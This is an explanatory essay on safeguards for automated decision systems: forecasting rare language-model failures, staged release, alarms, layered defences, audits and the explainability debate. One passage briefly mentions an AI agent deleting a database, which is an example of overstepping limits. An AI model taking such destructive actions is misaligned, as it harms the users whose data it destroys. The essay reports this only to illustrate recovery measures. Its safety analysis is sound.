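A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a question that received a safe answer may still have had a small chance of receiving a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper by Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to estimate that chance for every test question, even when it is tiny. This provides more information from each test than recording only whether the question produced a bad answer.

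A few questions were much more likely than the rest to elicit the behaviour being tested. As the researchers added more questions, the highest probabilities rose in a regular pattern. They extended this pattern to forecast the highest probability among up to a thousand times as many questions. The forecast could therefore alert a developer to a behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical, before it had occurred in any test.

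This method improves on the 3/n rule, which counts a near-failure the same as a perfectly safe answer. But researchers have to name a behaviour before they can measure how likely it is, so the method forecasts only how often listed failures will occur. The forecast also depends on future questions resembling the test questions.

### Staged release

No forecast covers every failure, but operators can limit the damage from those they didn't foresee. One way to do this is *staged release*, which means letting a system handle a few cases first and more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the lender's new model has an unknown fault that affects 1 decision in 500. If the lender used the model for all 100,000 decisions at once, the fault would harm about 200 people. If it started with 100 decisions and then allowed another 1,000, the fault would have an 89% chance of affecting someone during those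 stages and would harm about two people on average.

The lender must notice the harm before moving to the next stage, even if it doesn't know what the fault is. Missed payments may take a year to appear, and a wrongly refused applicant may never complain. A fault that affects 1 decision in 50,000 will probably get through both stages. Some failures arise only at full scale, such as when many copies of a trading program sell at the same moment.

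The first people to encounter a new system bear more of the risk, often without agreeing to it. Uber's car in Tempe was part of a small test fleet, an early stage of release, and the woman it killed had no part in the decision to test it there.

### Reversible effects and alarms

Operators can also delay when an action becomes permanent, as Replit does by keeping a removed database for seven days. The delay helps even when nobody predicted the cause, because people can restore the data without knowing why the agent deleted it. But the operator still has to predict how long people will take to notice the problem. Seven days is plenty for a missing database but far too short for a wrong entry in a credit file, which may go unseen until the person next applies for a loan.

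Alarms can give earlier notice. Every safeguard rests on assumptions, and an operator can have software check some of them. The lender might require the average income recorded from each payroll company to stay within 20% of the previous year's average. The payroll fault, which recorded a month's pay as a year's, would have cut that average to a twelfth of its usual value and set off the alarm, even if nobody had anticipated the fault.

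The same idea could have helped in Tempe. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in about three seconds, good evidence that it could not identify what was ahead. A rule to slow down whenever an object near the car's path keeps changing classification would not have needed to mention pedestrians or crosswalks. It would also have slowed the car for some harmless objects. Uber had already held back emergency braking because of false alarms, and Google warns that people come to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. Someone must also recognise an assumption before they can set an alarm to check it.

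### Reserves and irreversible harm

Setting aside money for compensation requires the least foresight about causes, because the operator needs to estimate how much a failure could cost but not how it would happen. The shop's total cap makes that estimate easy for one kind of loss, since a reserve of £40,000 covers the most the shop could wrongly pay out in an eight-hour day.

Harm to decision subjects is harder to cap. If a fault costs each wrongly refused applicant £2,000, the lender owes £100,000 when it affects 50 people and £10 million when it affects 5,000. A faulty model can make the same mistake everywhere at once, while loan officers' mistakes tend to be scattered, so a reserve based on past human errors may be far too small. Insurance can spread the cost, and Google suggests that governments explore it where ordinary liability rules do not work, but insurers set their prices from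 past losses and a new system has little loss history.

All these measures fail when the first serious error is irreversible. Staged release reduces the number of deaths and compensation can support a family, but neither can undo the first death. A recovery period is useless once an agent has published someone's medical records. For such harms, the operator has to make the worst outcome physically impossible, show that it is rare enough to accept, or not use the system. Showing that it is rare enough may not be feasible. A hospital that would accept no more than one death in a million decisions would need about three million representative trials without a death before it began using the system.

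Google accepts that withholding a system may sometimes be the right decision when the danger is severe and no reliable protection exists. But withholding a system can also cause harm, the same objection that applies to Robbins's ban on driverless cars. Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. These are the company's own figures, and they cover injuries, since deaths are too rare to measure in the same way. If the figures are roughly right, a rule keeping the cars off the road until someone had listed every possible failure would have led to hundreds more of these crashes. Much of this evidence also exists only because the cars were already carrying passengers.

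## How the safeguards combine, and what an explanation would add

A safeguard doesn't have to catch every error if others can catch the ones it misses. When a wrong refusal falls within the lender's bounds, a loan officer may still notice it, and if she doesn't, the applicant can appeal. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

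Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases, which means nine of the ten add nothing.

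### When miss rates can be multiplied

A safeguard's *miss rate* is the share of errors it lets through. Two safeguards are independent if knowing that one has missed an error does not change the chance that the other misses it too. Only then is it correct to multiply:

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂

A *common-cause failure* is one circumstance that defeats several safeguards at once. The term comes from fields such as nuclear safety, where the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Two cooling pumps on the same electricity supply will both stop when the supply fails, however reliable each pump is. If *q* is the chance that a common cause defeats both safeguards, then

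share missed by both = q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂

Suppose two safeguards each miss one error in 100 independently, and a common cause defeats both in one case in 1,000. Multiplying the miss rates gives one joint failure in 10,000 cases, but the true figure is about eleven, ten of them from the common cause. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes this point about protection systems in general.

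Safeguards can also fail together without any single fault, because some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). People with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult places. In *Modeling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that a second version adds some reliability, but that nobody can assume the failures are independent, and that it is hard to measure how dependent they are.

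AI systems have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a study in which language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. The paper also reports that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. An operator that uses one language model to filter another's outputs should therefore expect the filter to miss some of the errors the first model tends to make.

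Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give a more general formula, which they applied to a radiologist and a computer tool looking for signs of breast cancer:

share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if the radiologist and the tool tend to miss the same cancers. This can happen even if neither is given the other's answer, because a faint shadow is hard for both to detect. The covariance is negative if each tends to detect the cancers that the other tends to miss.

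### Obvious and plausible errors

Suppose the lender's 2,000 wrong decisions all pass through bounds, review and appeals. Of these, 500 are obvious, such as a loan of £9 million to a student. The other 1,500 are plausible, such as a refusal based on an income that is wrong but believable. Within each kind, the safeguards fail independently:

| | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
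| Wrong decisions at the start | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Missed by bounds | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Missed by review | 20% | 90% | 72.5% |
| Missed by appeals | 50% | 95% | 83.75% |
| Wrong decisions left at the end | 10 | about 1,283 | about 1,293 |

A lender that knew only the averages in the last column would multiply them and expect about 972 errors to remain. That estimate would be off by more than 300, even though every average is correct.

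This happens because each safeguard changes the mix of errors that reaches the next. The bounds remove 400 obvious errors and no plausible ones, so 1,500 of the 1,600 errors that reach the reviewers are plausible. The reviewers miss about 86% of this harder mix, rather than 72.5%. Nearly all the errors that then reach the appeal stage are of the kind that appeals seldom correct.

The table also indicates that extra effort would help more with plausible errors than with obvious ones. If the lender halved all three miss rates for obvious errors, it would correct about nine more decisions, whereas cutting its reviewers' miss rate for plausible errors from 90% to 80% would correct about 140 more.

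### What all three miss

Errors are most likely to get past these safeguards when the output is within bounds, the model's confidence is high, the result looks plausible to a reviewer, and the people affected do not complain.

The first three tend to occur together, because an output that closely resembles a correct one will usually satisfy the bounds, receive a high confidence score and look right to a person. In the payroll fault, for example, one false income gets past the range check, the confidence threshold and the loan officer. An applicant who reads that her income was too low may assume that the lender is simply strict and go elsewhere.

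Safeguards protect best when they rely on different evidence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends protection channels that use different measurements, technologies or power sources. A Danish case worker who looks at the signature herself is a separate channel in this sense, and so is a loan officer who asks for a payslip.

### How safeguards weaken one another

So far the example has assumed that each safeguard works equally well whatever the others do. In practice, adding one can make another worse.

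Clamping can hide an error from the reviewer, who would stop a £9,000 refund but may let it pass after software has reduced it to £200. Suppose the lender's bounds clamp the 400 obvious errors they catch to values that are wrong but plausible. Review and appeals would then miss 342 of those errors, compared with 40 if there were no bounds. The clamped errors are probably smaller, so the bounds might still reduce the total harm, but more people would end up with a wrong decision. The lender can avoid this by showing the reviewer the original number.

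Even a bound that rejects bad outputs affects the reviewers, because it leaves them fewer errors to find. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers searching for tools missed a much larger share of them when they were rare. Strigini and colleagues warn that, for similar reasons, it isn't safe to combine the miss rate of radiologists working alone with that of a cancer-detection tool. The radiologists' performance has to be measured with the tool in use, separately for the cancers it marks and the ones it doesn't.

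Reviewers may also relax because they know that applicants can appeal. If they missed 50% of obvious errors and 95% of plausible ones, about 1,379 errors would remain instead of 1,293. The appeal staff may assume that a colleague has already read the file carefully. If they can also see the model's score, the appeal may simply repeat the review.

### The San Francisco power cut

Review can also fail because too many cases need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding.

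Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, some signals had failed by noon, requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

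*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives a less favourable account. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city's records show at least four involving self-driving cars. The city accepts that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

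Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline that Waymo provides for them, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. People outside the company could use this hotline to get a car moved, so it was a kind of recourse. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had caused both the slow hotline answers and the delayed confirmations. The power cut therefore impaired both review and recourse.

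Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Such a failure can happen even when demand less than doubles. Suppose ten workers each answer one request a minute, and eight requests normally arrive each minute, so almost nobody waits. If 15 arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to join will wait 15 minutes.

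The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company would not tell the hearing how many it has for each car on the road. A figure for an ordinary day would not have settled whether there were enough, because requests that are largely unrelated on an ordinary day share a cause during a power cut. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear a street.

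Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. This keeps the queue short by removing some human review. Whether it makes the streets safer depends on how often remote workers' answers prevented mistakes.

The lender could face a similar surge in a recession, when appeals and doubtful applications would both increase while the number of staff stayed the same. It needs to decide beforehand what happens when the queue gets too long. Telling staff to work faster would lower the quality of review, but the lender could preserve it by taking in fewer applications for a while.

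### Audits of aggregate outcomes

Bounds, review and appeals all deal with one decision at a time. An *audit of aggregate outcomes* compares the results of many decisions, so it can find errors that look reasonable individually.

Suppose the lender refuses 30% of all applicants. Among 2,000 applicants whose employers use the faulty payroll company, it would expect about 600 refusals, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 40. Instead, it finds 900 refusals. A loan officer could read all 900 files without noticing a problem, since each shows a low income, but the total is strong evidence of one. If these applicants otherwise resemble the rest, about 300 of the refusals are mistakes. The audit doesn't show which 300, so someone has to trace the cause and reopen the cases.

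Audits can also detect gradual change. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital safety officer who watches for *drift*, a slow loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change, which no single diagnosis would reveal.

This makes an audit useful even if it finds few errors overall. Suppose an audit leads the lender to the causes of 30% of its plausible errors but none of the obvious ones. It misses 77.5% of all 2,000 errors, more than the 72.5% a second reviewer would miss. But a second reviewer with the same strengths as the first would leave about 1,156 errors, while the audit would leave about 908. Strigini and colleagues similarly argue that a tool especially good at finding the cancers radiologists find hardest could be very useful, even if it did much worse than radiologists on most others.

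Audits can raise false alarms and miss real problems. In a group of 50 applicants, the lender would expect 15 refusals, but it would see 22 or more about one time in 40 by chance. If it compared 200 groups of that size, it could expect about five such false alarms. The lender also has to think of which groups to compare and know who belongs to each. A real difference may have a legitimate cause, such as lower incomes. Comparing how often approved borrowers default can help, since a group that defaults much less may have faced a stricter standard. However, default rates can differ under the same standard if one group contains more very safe borrowers.

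Aggregate evidence can also create a duty to explain. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, plaintiffs in most American discrimination cases must first provide some evidence of intentional bias. But in some areas, including employment, housing and jury selection, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude a race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain them. An organisation that relies on an opaque system may be unable to do so.

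### An error found by reading the model

In a well-known medical case, an explanation revealed a hidden error. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a 1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

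The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk of death.

Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 15% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is correct about the hospital's past patients and will be correct on any further records from the same hospital. The prediction becomes wrong only when doctors act on it and send asthma patients home.

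Safeguards like the lender's would have had mixed success here. An output bound could have required doctors to admit everyone with asthma, but only if someone had thought to set one. A doctor reviewing the case would probably have known that asthma is dangerous, though she might have trusted a score that had usually been right. Appeals would have achieved little, since patients rarely object to being sent home. An audit of deaths by medical condition would have found the error only after some patients had died.

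The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, which had presumably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have removed the asthma problem from it, but they decided not to use the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that the rules had not revealed. They used a simpler, less accurate model instead. The network scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk and the simpler model scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

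In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up separate curves for each factor and for some pairs of factors. A doctor can look at each curve and correct it. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

Someone could have found the asthma problem without reading the neural network, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. But they would have had to suspect asthma first. A readable model displays every factor, so it can reveal failures nobody thought to test for.

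Reading the model also lets people see the general rule behind an error. One asthma patient with a low score looks like someone with a mild case, but the rule that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia looks absurd to any doctor. Reading the model can therefore expose errors that are plausible case by case, which bounds, review and appeals tend to miss. It doesn't expose every error, since a curve that slightly exaggerates the effect of age would look reasonable to a doctor too. It also works only for models small enough to read, because a person can examine a few dozen curves but not millions of weights.

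### Tested performance or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should not insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also often harmed patients with treatments based on convincing but false theories. London concludes that a system should be judged mainly by whether careful tests show it to be accurate and reliable for a particular use.

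Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of existing explanation methods, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A common method colours the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the output. The colours show where the influential features are, but not what they are. A doctor who sees colour over diseased lung may assume that the model detected the disease, when the output may have depended on an irrelevant feature in the same place. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough testing in varied settings instead of explanations for individual patients, though they accept that these methods can help developers and auditors investigate a model.

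The comparison with aspirin supports a stricter test than many AI systems receive. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial measures what happens when doctors use it. A test on old records measures only whether the predictions match what happened without the system, and the asthma model would have passed. A trial in which some doctors acted on the model's advice could have revealed the danger, though patients might have died as a result. The Swedish breast-screening trial was a test of this kind. Most lending and hiring systems have not been through a comparable trial. Operators also retrain their models and apply them to new groups of people, whereas aspirin stays the same.

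Cynthia Rudin, mentioned in the Danish case, denies that one must choose between accuracy and explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she agrees with Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations added to an opaque model are unreliable. A simple explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so an added explanation must sometimes be wrong. Rudin recommends using a model that people can read in the first place. Her main example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that draws on many more items. She proposes that nobody use an opaque model for an important decision if a readable one performs as well.

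If she is right about a particular task, giving up the opaque model loses no accuracy, so London's argument gives no reason to prefer it. They disagree only where the opaque model is more accurate. In the pneumonia project, the accuracy gap was large in the 1990s and had nearly disappeared by 2015, which suggests that more effort or better methods can close some gaps. Her claim is strongest for tables of well-defined facts, such as loan applications. It is harder to apply to free text, where the most capable systems are large language models and the explanations they write often leave out what influenced the answer.

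Before using an opaque model, the lender could therefore have a competent team build the best readable model it can and compare their errors. If the opaque model makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions and the readable one makes 2,050, being able to find faults and tell applicants the true reasons probably justifies the extra 50 errors. If the readable one makes 6,000, insisting on it would harm thousands of people.

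### What accuracy cannot supply

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) defends explanation on grounds that no improvement in accuracy could remove. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on institutions, such as employers and welfare agencies, that have power over them and that they cannot easily avoid.
2. They therefore have a strong interest in being able to speak up for themselves, both by planning around the institution's rules and by objecting when someone applies the rules wrongly.
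3. They can do neither unless they know what the rules are and how the institution applied them.
4. They therefore have a right to explanations, even from an institution that seldom makes mistakes.

Suppose a welfare agency's opaque system is right 99.9% of the time. A claimant it refuses still cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake, or whether working fewer hours would make her eligible. An appeal would help her find out whether the refusal was a mistake, but not whether working fewer hours would change the result. Counterfactual advice would help with the question about hours, provided the system did not change before she acted on it.

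An opponent can reply that a right to an explanation harms other people when it requires a less accurate system. If a readable system would wrongly refuse 1,000 more claimants, those people have a strong complaint against a right that mainly helps others to plan. Vredenburgh's argument seems most persuasive where the difference in accuracy is small, or where people have to arrange their lives around the decision.

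Work from 2025 and 2026 narrows the disagreement but does not end it. Müller argues that people need justification to a degree that depends on the stakes, not full transparency. Since people also explain themselves poorly, he leaves open how far the demand should go. He thinks the aim for now should be to enable people who use AI systems to explain the decisions they base on them. But he also describes *deep opacity*, which even experts cannot remove however carefully they build the system. For such a system, better explanation methods will not help, and an institution that owes people reasons has to use something else.

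Gaube and colleagues (2026) suggest that explainability and other forms of transparency may be necessary for effective oversight. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which explanations did little for reviewers, but both findings can hold if explanations mainly help people who examine the system as a whole. A reviewer with three minutes for each file has little use for a chart of influential factors, but an auditor who has found 300 unexpected refusals could use an accurate one to trace the cause.

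Müller's aim is achievable when the person using the system has her own reasons for the decision. A loan officer can tell an applicant that the bank does not lend to anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and the applicant can check whether hers do. This is an honest justification if the officer would have refused on that ground whatever the model's score. If the officer would have approved the loan if not for the score, the debt rule is not why the bank refused, and an applicant who pays off her debts may be refused again.
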